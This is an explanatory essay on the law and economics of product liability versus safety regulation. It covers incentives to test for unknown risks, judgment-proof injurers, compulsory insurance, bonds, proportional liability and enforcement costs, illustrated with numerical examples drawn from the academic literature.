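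A low-cost seller can pretend to the regulator that its costs are high. Suppose that a unit costs one kind of seller 10 to make and the other kind 12, and that high-cost sellers should ideally make 100 units. If the regulator covers high-cost sellers' costs, a low-cost seller posing as one would receive 12 per unit and keep a profit of 200. To get low-cost sellers to reveal their costs, the regulator has to leave them at least that much profit, which economists call an information rent. The regulator can reduce the rent to 160 by having high-cost sellers make only 80 units, but society then loses 20 units that would have been worth more than they cost. The best menu of contracts leaves low-cost sellers some rent and gives up some of the high-cost sellers' output.

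If sellers can pay any fine, the regulator can use fines to induce first-best care, and the accident risk doesn't worsen the loss of output caused by sellers' hidden costs. When fines can't exceed a seller's profits, the problem of inducing care becomes connected to the problem of getting sellers to reveal their costs. The regulator can't seize the part of a low-cost seller's profit that it can't see, so that seller has less reason to take care. The best response is to pay low-cost sellers extra when no accident occurs. This encourages care and rewards them for admitting that their costs are low, so the regulator has less need to cut the output of high-cost sellers.

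Hiriart and Martimort call the complete scheme "highly hypothetical". It would require the regulator to commit in advance to every reward and fine, and to control the seller's contracts with its customers. An ordinary agency could more realistically ask firms to declare facts that an accident would later expose, such as how much of a chemical they keep on site, and fine those whose declarations prove false.

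## Choosing when neither firms nor regulators yet know the risk

Sometimes nobody yet knows whether a new product is dangerous. Firms then have nothing to disclose, and asking who knows more doesn't help much in choosing between liability and a safety standard. The choice still matters because it affects who has a reason to investigate. A firm that expects to pay for harm benefits from discovering a danger early, but if it owes nothing for harm once it meets a standard, the regulator must do the research or order firms to do it.

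### When liability makes a firm test

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) considers an injurer who can pay a fixed cost to learn how dangerous an activity is before deciding how much care to take. Suppose a firm is about to sell a wood preservative that has a 20% chance of being toxic, and a test would show whether it is. If it is toxic, it will do 100 of harm, or 20 if the firm spends 30 on a sealant. If it isn't toxic, the sealant has no benefit.

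Without the test, the firm should leave the sealant out, because expected harm is then 20, while adding the sealant would bring the combined cost of sealant and expected harm to 34. With the test, the firm adds the sealant only if the preservative is toxic, and the combined cost averages 10. The test therefore saves society 10, and the firm should run it if it costs less than that.

Under strict liability the firm bears all these costs, so it tests exactly when it should. Under a negligence rule, the outcome depends on what the court expects the firm to have known.

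| Rule | What knowing the result saves the firm | Runs a test costing 5? | Runs a test costing 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | Yes | No |
| Negligence: what the firm knew | Nothing (it costs the firm 6) | No | No |
| Negligence: what the firm should have known | 14 if the test was worth running, otherwise nothing | Yes | No |
| Negligence: how dangerous the product really was | 14 | Yes | Yes |

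If the court considers only what the firm knew, the firm gains by not testing. The sealant isn't justified for an untested preservative, so the firm can leave it out and owe nothing, while a firm that discovers the preservative is toxic has to spend 30 on the sealant. A court that judges the firm by how dangerous the product really was gives it a reason to test too much. By testing and adding the sealant where necessary, the firm escapes liability even for the 20 of harm that the sealant doesn't prevent, so the test is worth more to the firm than to society.

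A court can avoid both errors by asking what the firm should have known, that is, whether the test was worth its cost. Faure, Visscher and Weber draw this lesson from Shavell's analysis in *Liability for Unknown Risks*. Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015), in *Learning by Negligence*, add that a court could set separate requirements for research and for care, and hold the firm liable if it fell short on either. But the court then has to work out, years later, what the test would have cost and how likely the danger seemed at the time, which it doesn't have to do under strict liability.

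A firm gains most from staying ignorant when the danger seems unlikely. If the preservative had a 60% chance of being toxic, even a firm that hadn't tested it would have to add the sealant. A test could then only help the firm, by showing that the sealant was unnecessary, and would save both the firm and society 12 on average. The firm would run any worthwhile test, even if the court considered only what the firm knew.

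Strict liability works this well only if the firm expects to pay in full. If the firm in the original example could pay no more than 60, which is 40% less than its worst-case liability, knowing the test result would save it 2 instead of 10, reducing its incentive to test by 80%.

### Penalties that reward evidence

Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, ask how to make such a firm test enough. In their model a product is either risky or safe, and the firm watches a running total of test results:

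X_t = (−1 + 2y)t + σB_t

Here y is 1 if the product is risky and 0 if it is safe, t is time, B_t is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. The total tends to rise if the product is risky and fall if it is safe, but the trend takes time to stand out from the noise. The firm launches the product if the total falls far enough and abandons it if the total rises far enough.

The firm chooses when to stop so as to maximise the expected value of

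d(π − yψ) − cτ

where d is 1 if it launches and 0 if it doesn't, π is its profit, ψ is the penalty if the product does damage, and c is the cost of each unit of testing time, τ. The penalty can't exceed a cap, l, which is less than the damage, L. Society's sum has the same form, with the social benefit of the product, β, in place of π and the full damage in place of ψ.

Proposition 1 is that the firm launches on weaker evidence than society would want, even if every firm that does damage pays the maximum penalty. The proof requires l/π to be less than L/β, meaning that the worst outcome harms the firm less, relative to its profit, than it harms society, relative to the benefit. The firm therefore accepts more risk. It also gains less from getting the decision right, so it stops paying for tests sooner.

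The regulator can do better with a penalty that falls as the firm gathers more reassuring evidence. Suppose, in millions, that profit is 10, the social benefit 20, the damage 200 and the cap 50. The firm estimates a 14% chance of damage. Another round of tests would cost 4 and have an 80% chance of lowering that estimate to 5% and a 20% chance of raising it to 50%.

With a flat penalty of 50, launching at once is worth 10 − 7 = 3 to the firm. Testing first and launching only after a good result has an expected value of 0.8 × (10 − 2.5) − 4 = 2, so the firm doesn't test. Society would lose 8 from an immediate launch but gain 4 if the firm tested first and launched only after a good result.

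Now suppose the regulator reduces the penalty to 20 for a firm that tests and gets the good result. Testing before launch is then worth 0.8 × (10 − 1) − 4 = 3.2, so the firm tests. If the penalty were 20 for everyone, launching immediately would be worth 7.2, and the firm would not test. The firm tests because the penalty is lower with the good result than without it.

Poggi and Strulovici prove that a penalty falling in steps can induce a wide range of stricter launch thresholds. The firm doesn't have to declare its beliefs in advance, whereas it would under the menus of contracts that Hiriart and colleagues studied. The regulator publishes one schedule and looks at the evidence only if damage occurs. Firms that start out more worried about their product test to a stricter threshold under any such schedule, because testing is useful only when it prevents the launch of a risky product.

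The scheme depends on the regulator seeing, after an accident, the evidence the firm had when it launched. A firm that could discard bad results would get the lower penalty without deserving it, so the regulator would probably need firms to register each test before running it.

Removing the cap wouldn't fully solve the problem either. If the firm in the example had to pay the full 200, it would abandon the product without further testing, because it would bear all of the damage but receive only half of the benefit.

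### Approval, withdrawal and liability as evidence arrives

That gap between a firm's profit and the benefit to society is central to *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022), which models learning that continues after launch. Before launch, the firm pays for tests. Afterwards, evidence comes from use, which costs nothing to collect but exposes people to any harm. Someone has to decide when to give up on the product, when to launch it and when to withdraw it. An unregulated firm earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so it launches immediately and never withdraws.

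Under liability, the firm decides how long to test, when to launch and when to withdraw the product, but it pays damages for as long as a bad product stays on the market. Under withdrawal regulation, the firm chooses when to launch, and the regulator orders the product off the market once the evidence is bad enough. Under authorisation, the regulator controls both launch and withdrawal, and the firm decides only how long to keep testing.

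Full liability achieves the social optimum if the firm receives the whole benefit of a good product. If the firm receives only part of the benefit, full liability discourages it too much. Suppose a good vaccine is worth 100 a year to society, of which the maker earns 30, and a bad vaccine costs society 50 a year after counting the maker's profit. Under full liability, the maker of a bad vaccine would pay 80 a year, turning its profit of 30 into a loss of 50, the same as society's. With only 30 a year to gain from a good vaccine, the maker would give up on promising vaccines too soon, launch too late and withdraw too readily.

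Liability of 45 would leave the maker with a gain of 30 or a loss of 15, the same ratio as society's gain of 100 or loss of 50, so it would withdraw at the right time. But its stakes would be only 30% of society's, while each test would cost as much, so it would still test too little. As a result, it would abandon some vaccines and launch others on too little evidence.

A withdrawal order can take the vaccine off the market at the same point without making the firm pay for the harm done before then. Henry and colleagues show that the firm then keeps testing for longer, although it may launch on less evidence. Authorisation prevents the early launch. But if the firm receives nearly all the benefit of a good product, authorisation alone leads it to keep testing products that society would be better off abandoning, because it hopes for the profit and doesn't bear the harm.

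The best combination of liability and regulation depends on how much others gain from a good product. If they gain little, the regulator should set approval and withdrawal standards at the ideal level and use liability to discourage firms from pursuing poor prospects. If they gain a lot, it should drop liability and make both standards more lenient than the ideal, so that firms have more reason to test.

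Henry and colleagues think that practice broadly follows this pattern. Ordinary products face mainly liability, aircraft face fairly lenient certification plus liability, and drugs face clinical trials but rarely liability. The Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification, while a drug takes about twelve years from preclinical testing to approval. Drugs fit the pattern only partly, since a twelve-year process is not lenient. They reply that surveillance after approval is weak. However, they rank the sectors by judgement and don't measure how much of the benefit firms receive.

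The model also assumes that firms can pay whatever they owe and that everyone sees the test results. Approval becomes less attractive if firms can hide bad results from the regulator.

Withdrawing an approval is useful only if it can undo enough of the damage at a reasonable cost. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study activities that are costly to reverse and work out when a regulator should commit not to reconsider an approval.

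Sometimes nobody can learn the risk without using the product. Goeschl and Pfrommer give the example of a modified crop whose genes might spread to neighbouring farms. Suppose each farmer would gain 10 a season from the crop and could plant a buffer strip for 3. The crop is equally likely to be harmless or to do 16 of harm despite the buffer. The expected cost is 11 (3 for the buffer and 8 in expected harm), so under strict liability nobody plants the crop and nobody learns whether it is safe.

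A season of planting would leave society worse off by an expected 1 per farmer. If the crop proved harmless, each farmer could gain 10 in every later season. Under a negligence rule that required only the buffer, a farmer would keep 7 of the 10 and would plant. Goeschl and Pfrommer find that negligence can therefore be better than strict liability when an activity's immediate benefits don't justify it but the information it produces is valuable enough. However, the neighbours would bear an expected 8 of harm per farmer without compensation. Courts would also have to set the required care partly to limit how many farmers plant, which is an unusual way to decide what counts as careful.

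### Whether the firm or the regulator should investigate

An agency's advantage with facts common to many firms also applies to facts nobody has discovered yet. If ten firms sold the wood preservative, a test costing 12 would save 100 in total, but no single firm would pay for it. A regulator could run the test once and publish the result. Faure and colleagues see this as an advantage of regulation, but expect firms to be better at spotting entirely new risks because firms are closer to production.

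Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, compare what it costs the firm and the regulator to investigate a product's harms. In their model a firm divides limited resources between developing the product and investigating its harms, so investigating more lowers the chance of successful development. The regulator can investigate only after launch. Responsibility should fall mainly on whichever side can investigate at lower cost. They suggest this would be regulators in aerospace, where methods of assessing harm are well established, and firms in the case of digital platforms, which regulators find hard to assess.

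Getting the firm to do its share of the investigating is difficult. The regulator in the model needs proof of harm to fine a firm, but it may be able to ban a product without proof. It cares more about consumers than profits, and the right mix of fines, powers to ban and investigation budgets can correct that bias. But the mix that produces the best decisions after launch gives the firm no reason to investigate before launch. If the regulator would allow the product while its harm was unknown, evidence of harm could only lead to a fine. If the regulator would ban it, evidence might prevent the ban, but the maximum fine would take all the profit.

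Figueroa and colleagues conclude that firms will investigate only if the rules make the regulator's later decisions somewhat worse. For example, the rules could limit fines for very dangerous products, so that a firm keeps some profit if its evidence averts a ban. Their result is bleaker than Shavell's partly because they consider products that firms can't easily modify, whereas the preservative firm gained from testing because it could add a sealant.

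When firms race for the same market, each investigates the risk less than a monopolist would, because investigating slows it down. Total investigation can still be higher because several firms are doing it, especially if luck largely determines who wins.

### Excusing harm that nobody could have known about

Lawmakers must also decide whether producers should be liable for dangers that science couldn't have detected when a product was launched. The European Community's 1985 product liability directive, whose replacement the EU adopted in 2024, made producers strictly liable for defective products but gave them a "development risks" defence. A producer could escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at launch could not have revealed the defect. Member states could remove the defence, and Faure and colleagues report that only Luxembourg and Finland did so for all products.

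Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott, whom Faure and colleagues cite, defend the excuse on the ground that nobody can take care against an unknown danger. The fear of liability may drive firms out of useful activities. Peter Huber adds that a firm may keep selling an old product with familiar risks instead of a new one that is safer overall, because it can predict what the old one will cost in damages.

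The main objection is that scientific knowledge depends partly on what firms choose to investigate. Faure and colleagues would allow the defence only if further research would have cost more than it was worth. In the preservative example, the firm would be excused if the test cost 12 but not if it cost 5, even if no scientist had yet suspected the ingredient. By the same reasoning, a small firm might deserve an excuse for missing a danger that specialists knew about but that was expensive for it to discover.

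In Shavell's analysis, strict liability doesn't need the defence to prevent excessive research, because a firm that bears all the harm already declines the test costing 12. The defence does increase sales, because the price no longer covers the unforeseen harm. Higher sales are a disadvantage for an ordinary product but may be an advantage for a medicine that benefits people who don't buy it.

Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* offers a newer argument for immunity. It shows that when nobody can know about a harm until some early customers have suffered it, ordinary strict liability can distort testing in either direction. A seller may secretly test too much, to drop or fix a harmful product before the public detects the harm, or test too little, for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. Courts could correct this only with punitive damages tailored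 to the circumstances, and immunity is a simpler way to remove the distortion. The argument doesn't excuse a firm that skipped a worthwhile test that could have revealed the harm before any customer suffered it.

Evidence on how liability affects research is mixed. Henry and colleagues cite work by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that greater liability risk for medical implants reduced innovation further up the supply chain, in contrast with some earlier findings. For products that society badly needs, the government can take over the liability instead of leaving victims without compensation. Makers of a swine flu vaccine agreed to sell it in the United States only after the federal government agreed to be the sole defendant in any lawsuit over harm from the vaccine.

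## Checking whether injurers would be sued and could pay

A firm that knows about a danger has a reason to act only if it expects to pay for the harm. It may not expect to pay because it lacks the money or because nobody would sue. Economists often treated these as one problem, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction matters because a court can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages, but it can't collect money an injurer doesn't have.

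### What limited assets do to care and activity

Economists call injurers judgment-proof if they own too little to pay for the harm they may cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that limited assets distort people's decisions about whether to engage in a risky activity and how much care to take.

Suppose a contractor stores solvents in a yard beside some houses, and a fire would do $1 million of damage to the houses. The chance of a fire is 1.5% a year, or 1% if the contractor spends $2,000 a year on precautions. The precautions are well worth taking because they reduce expected harm from $15,000 to $10,000 a year, which saves more than the $2,000 they cost.

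Under strict liability, a contractor who owns $100,000 would lose only that $100,000 in a fire. The precautions therefore save the contractor only $500 a year in expected damages, so the contractor skips them. The contractor will also keep the yard open for a profit of $2,000, because he expects to pay only $1,500 a year in damages, even though the yard does $15,000 of expected harm.

As their assets rise, contractors start taking proper care before they make the right decision about activity. A contractor with $400,000 has just enough at stake to take the precautions. But the contractor still expects to pay only $6,000 a year in precautions and damages for a yard that costs society $12,000. The activity decision is fully right only when the contractor owns enough to pay the whole $1 million.

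As in Shavell's formal example, limited assets weaken care less under the negligence rule. Under that rule, precautions save the contractor 1.5% of its assets instead of 0.5%, so assets of about $133,000 are enough to make precautions worthwhile. But neither the negligence rule nor a safety standard corrects the activity decision, because a careful contractor pays only the $2,000 for precautions.

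A legal cap on damages, such as the one that protects nuclear operators, weakens incentives in much the same way as limited assets.

### When care uses up the assets

Shavell assumed that taking care doesn't reduce what an injurer can later pay in damages. This is reasonable for care such as driving slowly. But if care costs money, an injurer who might go bankrupt pays for it partly with money that victims could otherwise collect. T. Randolph Beard argued in 1990 that such injurers may take too much care, and Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, work out when this happens.

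Suppose an accident would do 100 of harm. Spending 20 on care leaves a 40% chance of an accident, while spending 50 leaves a 12% chance. Spending 20 is better for society, because care and expected harm then total 60 instead of 62. An owner with assets of 120 who spends 20 has 100 left to pay for the harm, and bears the full 60. If the owner spends 50, only 70 remains for the victims, and the owner's expected cost is 50 plus 12% of 70, or 58.40. The owner therefore spends 50, which is too much. Owners with much smaller assets still take too little care.

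The effect is noticeable here because accidents are common. Victims contribute to the cost of care only when an accident happens, so if the chance of an accident is one in a thousand, they contribute on average a tenth of a cent per dollar spent on care. With the accident probabilities in Shavell's formal example, an injurer who could do $55,000 of harm would overspend on care by less than a cent.

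Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) point out in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* that if a company might go bankrupt, its shareholders do better to take spare cash out as dividends immediately. A dollar spent on care then costs them a full dollar, and the company takes too little care, as Shavell predicted. The possibility of excessive care is therefore a weak reason to worry less about judgment-proof companies.

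Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest distinguish precautions that make an accident less likely, such as a ship's radar, from those that reduce the harm if one happens, such as lifeboats. A shipowner with assets of 100 gains nothing from lifeboats that would reduce the harm from 240 to 120, because the owner loses 100 either way. If the chance of an accident is 10%, the lifeboats would reduce expected harm by 12, but only the victims would benefit. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that such an owner may do without lifeboats and spend more than the ideal amount on radar. Where injurers have few assets, a regulator with limited time should probably start with equipment that limits damage.

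### Companies that arrange to be unable to pay

Companies can also choose how much they stand to lose. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Inspectors later found Kepone dust all over the plant floor, and both companies had illegally discharged the chemical into the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32, according to Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999).

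Shipping companies made similar arrangements around the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in US waters. Some prepared to divide their fleets into companies that owned one ship each, so that they would lose at most one ship to claims from a spill. Van 't Veld and colleagues cite figures showing that such companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The comparison starts ten years before the Act, so some of the increase may have had other causes.

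Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for evidence across the US economy that companies were moving dangerous work into separate firms. They studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure, which gives a company years to do this. Their regressions covered the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, when companies' potential liability to workers rose sharply. They measured an industry's hazard by how often its workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens, and found a strong association between this measure and the entry of small firms.

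The association doesn't show that large companies set up the new firms. Van ’t Veld and colleagues suggest instead that independent small firms can undercut larger rivals because they can avoid part of the cost of accidents through bankruptcy. Under either explanation, stricter liability moves some dangerous work to firms that can't pay for the harm.

Alberini and Austin tested whether strict liability nevertheless reduces harm. They followed the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1987 to 1995. Some states made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous sites, while others required proof of negligence. The number with strict liability rose from 27 to 40. Alberini and Austin measured harm by the number of people injured each year in chemical spills at plants, which averaged 13 per state.

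When Alberini and Austin modelled states' choice to adopt strict liability, the rule appeared to cut injuries by about half. States with a history of spills and injuries were more likely to adopt it. In estimates that ignored this, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states, and still about 40% more when the model allowed for fixed differences between states. Among the states with strict liability, injuries fell by roughly 10% for every five years the rule had been in force.

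The reversal depends heavily on the method. The model predicts which states adopt strict liability partly from their past spills and injuries, but past spills may also predict current ones directly, for example because a state's plants are old. Alberini and Austin also could not calculate standard errors that allowed for both stages of the estimation, so the result is less certain than their figures suggest.

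The findings on plant size in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* are more relevant to the ability to pay. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no detectable difference. In states with negligence rules, a 1% increase in larger plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries. We would expect this pattern if strict liability led large companies to pass risky work to small ones. The abstract of another version of the paper adds that the number of small firms has not necessarily grown, so existing ones may have taken on riskier work. However, the number of employees is only a rough guide to what a firm can pay, and the data don't show who subcontracted to whom.

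### Making injurers buy insurance

Liability insurance can make injurers pay for a risk in advance, even if they couldn't pay for the accident itself. Suppose the contractor with $100,000 must insure against the full $1 million of harm. An insurer that can check the precautions and just covers its expected costs will charge $10,000 a year if the contractor takes them and $15,000 otherwise. The contractor will then spend $2,000 on precautions to save $5,000 in premiums. Its total cost of $12,000 equals the cost to society, so it has the right incentives for both how much care to take and how much work to do.

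The contractor wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover damages that the contractor would otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Shavell (1986) shows that injurers in this position never buy insurance if they are indifferent to risk, and buy it only if their assets are above a certain level if they dislike risk. This reluctance to insure is the main argument for making insurance compulsory.

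If the insurer can't observe precautions, it has to charge $15,000 whatever the contractor does, and a fully covered contractor has no reason to take them. Without insurance, a contractor with $100,000 wouldn't take precautions either, but one with $500,000 would, to save $2,500 a year in expected damages. Compulsory insurance therefore raises the second contractor's chance of a fire from 1% to 1.5%. It still improves the decision whether to run the yard, because the premium equals the expected harm.

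A deductible, the part of a claim that the policyholder pays, would preserve some incentive to take care. If the contractor with $500,000 had to pay the first $450,000 of any claim, the precautions would still be worthwhile. But a deductible can't make people risk more than they own, and the premium leaves them with less to lose. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2004, final version 2005) gives the example of someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium. If an accident would bankrupt that person with or without insurance, buying insurance reduces the amount at stake from $200,000 to $170,000, so the person takes less care.

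A safety standard is no better than insurance if the regulator, like insurers, can't observe the precautions. Insurance works better when insurers can inspect precautions better than the regulator can, or when the main problem is that too many people carry on the activity.

Insurers' record as inspectors is mixed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects examples of insurers that enforced private safety codes, audited companies and funded safety research. Other insurers charged too little for risk to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply only on paper and hide information. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts prevent more harm than policyholders cause by taking less care once they are covered.

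Trout expects insurance to have the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophic accidents that affect outsiders, since customers, unlike outsiders, can avoid a product they know to be dangerous. But in a case study of companies developing the most advanced AI, Trout argues that insurers would need a government mandate to do this well. The mandate should concentrate on catastrophic risks, encourage a specialised insurer, and stop companies from satisfying it through an insurer they own. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund the research. The framework explains when insurers might reduce harm but doesn't measure how often they do.

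Compulsory insurance also fails if nobody will sell it, because the mandate would then close down firms that were willing to pay for the risk they created. Alberini and Austin cite a 1987 US General Accounting Office report in which insurers complained that federal rules on liability for hazardous sites had made pollution insurance harder to get.

### Minimum assets and bonds

A government could instead bar anyone with too few assets from the activity. If every contractor had to have $400,000 in assets, those who remained would choose to take the precautions, and no insurer would have to check. But the rule would also exclude a contractor with $100,000 whose yard earned $20,000 a year, more than the $15,000 of harm the yard would be expected to cause without any precautions.

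Shavell proves that some minimum asset requirement is worthwhile only if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm it does when people take no care. The best minimum is always below the harm an accident would do, because people whose assets fall just short of that harm have almost the right incentives. Excluding them prevents very little harm and stops some of them from doing something worthwhile.

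Compulsory insurance often excludes fewer of the people who should take part than a minimum asset requirement does. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and should stay out, while the rest would gain 15 and should take part. If people must own at least 50 to take part, those who qualify expect to pay at least 5 in damages, which is enough to deter the ones who would gain only 5. But the requirement also excludes everyone who would gain 15 and owns less than 50. Full insurance costs 10, so among people who would gain 15, it excludes only those who own less than 10.

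Even then, a firm that can borrow against its future earnings need not be excluded. Someone like a driver with little money is most at risk of unfair exclusion, because they may value driving highly but can't turn that value into cash to pay a premium. Shavell also finds that both kinds of requirement tend to do more harm than good when a firm's victims are its own customers.

A minimum asset requirement is easy to check when a firm applies for a licence but harder to enforce afterwards, because the firm could pay out the money as dividends long before any accident. A bond deals with this by putting the money beyond the firm's reach. The firm either deposits the money with the government or pays a company called a surety to guarantee it. The surety has to pay if the firm defaults, so it has good reason to check the firm's finances and safety record first.

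Bonds work best when the cost is fairly predictable, as with plugging an oil well at the end of its life. They are less suited to rare disasters. For example, the solvent contractor would have to lock up $1 million to cover a 1% annual risk, and a smaller bond would leave some of the harm uncovered.

Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) uses state records to study what happened when Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds in the early 2000s. About 6% of producers left the industry immediately. Most were small firms, with worse environmental records than those that stayed. Among the smallest 80% of remaining firms, oil production fell by about 4% on average. Environmental outcomes, including groundwater contamination, improved. The pattern suggests that bankruptcy had been subsidising small producers and that the rule drove out many of the more harmful ones, though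 it doesn't prove that every firm that left should have.

### Making lenders and parent companies pay

The law can also make someone richer pay what the injurer can't. Suppose the contractor has $100,000 and the law makes the bank that lends to it liable for the remaining $900,000 of damage. The bank expects to pay $9,000 a year if the contractor takes precautions and $13,500 if not. If the bank can inspect the yard, it will offer a cheaper loan to a careful contractor, which gives the contractor a reason to take the precautions.

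A bank that can't inspect the yard will charge more for the loan. The higher charge leaves the contractor with less to lose in a fire, so the contractor may take less care, as happens when an insurer can't observe precautions. According to Shavell's 2004 paper, Rohan Pitchford found in 1995 that making lenders only partly liable is generally best for this reason. A parent company is a better candidate for liability than a bank if it already controls how its subsidiary works. Courts can sometimes hold shareholders liable for a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil.

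Extending liability also gives rich companies a reason to avoid dangerous business, or to leave it to companies with less to lose. When the Oil Pollution Act threatened cargo owners as well as shipping companies with liability, some refiners stopped taking ownership of oil until it reached their plants. A Texas trader offered to own the oil during the voyage, and bear the liability, for at least ten cents a barrel.

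### Harm that nobody sues over

Sometimes victims don't sue because the harm is spread across too many people. If a leak costs each of 20,000 households $50, it does $1 million of harm, but no household will spend $500 on a lawyer to recover $50. A group lawsuit can solve this if the courts allow one and the victims can show what caused their losses.

Delay makes suits less likely because records disappear and witnesses die. It also gives the firm time to close or move its assets, which can reduce its ability to pay. An analyst can roughly estimate the chance of suit by comparing the number of successful claims with an independent estimate of harm. If epidemiologists estimate that a chemical causes 1,000 illnesses a year and only 50 lead to compensation, the chance is about 5%.

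Raising damages to h/q, the harm divided by the probability of suit, makes up for the chance that an injurer won't be sued only if the injurer can afford the larger award. Suppose a spill does $200,000 of harm and the polluter has a one-in-four chance of being sued. A polluter with $300,000 could pay for the actual harm, but not the $800,000 the court would have to award. Its expected payment is only $75,000, which is more than the $50,000 expected under ordinary damages but far less than the $200,000 harm.

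If the chance of suit were 1%, the polluter would have to be able to pay $20 million to have the right incentive to prevent the same spill. Insurance could cover the larger award in principle, but the law forbids insurance against some civil penalties.

When victims can't prove what made them ill, courts could make a firm pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the illness. Suppose 10,000 workers use a solvent, and 1% of them would develop a certain cancer anyway. If the solvent raises the rate to 1.8%, there are 180 cases, and the solvent caused 80 of them. No one can tell which 80, but the chance that the solvent caused any particular case is about 44%.

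Courts ordinarily ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so here the firm would pay nothing. If the solvent raised the rate to 2.5%, the chance that it caused any given case would be 60%, and the firm would owe damages for all 250 cases, although it caused only 150. The firm could escape liability by reducing the rate from 2.1% to 1.9%, and would then have no reason to reduce it further. Under proportional liability, it would pay 44% of the damages in each of the 180 cases, or 60% in each of the 250, so the total would match the harm it caused.

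Courts can use a similar approach when many firms sold the same harmful product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy to recover damages from its makers in proportion to each maker's market share, because the women couldn't identify which company had made the pills.

Proportional liability needs good evidence of how much the product raises the risk, and courts would have to hear many claims from people the product didn't harm. Proportional liability also gives each patient less to sue for when the probability of causation is only slightly above half. If the cancer takes thirty years to appear, the firm must still exist and have enough money to pay.

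## Comparing enforcement costs and the mistakes of courts and agencies

Group lawsuits and proportional liability would make injurers pay for more of the harm they cause, but would also give courts more work. That extra work affects the answer to the fourth question, whether liability or regulation costs less to run. Shavell returned to this question in the 2012 paper on enforcement, which compares regulation with the negligence rule.

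### Checking every restaurant or only those that have fires

Suppose a restaurant has a 4% long-term risk of a fire that would cause $100,000 of harm, and sprinklers would cut the risk to 1%. Sprinklers cost $2,000 and reduce expected harm by $3,000, so the law should require them if enforcement costs less than $1,000 per restaurant. Shavell assumes that inspectors and courts never make mistakes, and that either can check for sprinklers at a cost of $500.

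If inspectors visit every restaurant, enforcement costs $500 per restaurant. Under the negligence rule, a court checks only after a fire. A restaurant without sprinklers would expect to pay $4,000 in damages, so all restaurants install them and only 1% have fires. Checking then costs an average of $5 per restaurant. Regulation stops being worthwhile when a check costs more than $1,000, compared with $100,000 for the negligence rule.

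Inspectors could save money by visiting only some restaurants, chosen at random. If the fine for having no sprinklers were $100,000, the same as the damages after a fire, a 2% chance of inspection would be enough to make restaurants comply. Enforcement would then cost $10 per restaurant and would be worthwhile as long as each inspection cost less than $50,000.

Random inspection still costs twice as much as the negligence rule. Under the negligence rule, a restaurant without sprinklers has a 4% chance of facing a check, and installing them reduces that chance to 1%. The 4% chance is enough to make restaurants comply, so courts have to check only 1% of them. Inspectors have to visit 2% of restaurants even when all of them comply.

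Courts can keep this advantage even where fires are common despite sprinklers. If sprinklers cut the risk of fire from 8% to 5%, courts that examined every fire would make more checks than random inspectors, but they would need to examine only some fires. If victims sued after one fire in four, a restaurant without sprinklers would have a 2% chance of being checked, which is just enough to make it install them. Courts would then check only 1.25% of restaurants.

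Shavell's proof also implies that the negligence rule can be cheaper than random inspection only if a court's check doesn't cost too much more than an inspector's. In the first example, sprinklers cut the risk to a quarter of its original level, so courts need at least a quarter as many checks as random inspectors, and each check must cost less than four times an inspector's. In the second example, the limit is 1.6 times.

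These comparisons depend on a very large fine for a missing sprinkler system. If the maximum fine were $10,000, inspectors would have to visit a fifth of restaurants, at an average cost of $100. But the threat of that fine would lead even a restaurant with only $10,000 in assets to install sprinklers. The negligence rule would not, because such a restaurant would expect to lose only $400 by doing without them.

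Enforcement costs less when it waits for harm, so an agency could make the same saving as a court by inspecting restaurants only after fires and fining those without sprinklers. Waiting also makes it affordable to examine behaviour in more detail. For example, a court could ask whether a restaurant hung paper decorations too close to hot halogen lamps, while a fire inspector usually works from a fixed list.

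### What lawsuits cost in practice

Real lawsuits cost far more than $500. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports in *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025) that medical negligence claims settled in England in 2024–25 cost £3.6 billion. According to The Independent, this included £538 million for claimants' legal costs and £159 million for the health service's defence. Together, these legal costs were 19% of the total, or about £52,000 for each of the 13,329 claims.

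Legal costs take a much larger share of small claims than of large ones. Claims worth less than £25,000 cost £183 million in total, according to the Law Gazette, and only 21% of that went to damages. In the United States, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *New Study U.S. Tort System Costs $443 Billion* (2022) found that 53 cents of every dollar spent on the system in 2020 reached plaintiffs. The Chamber is a business lobby, and its headline figure includes compensation, which only transfers money from injurers to victims. The other 47 cents, about $208 billion in all, is closer to the administrative cost.

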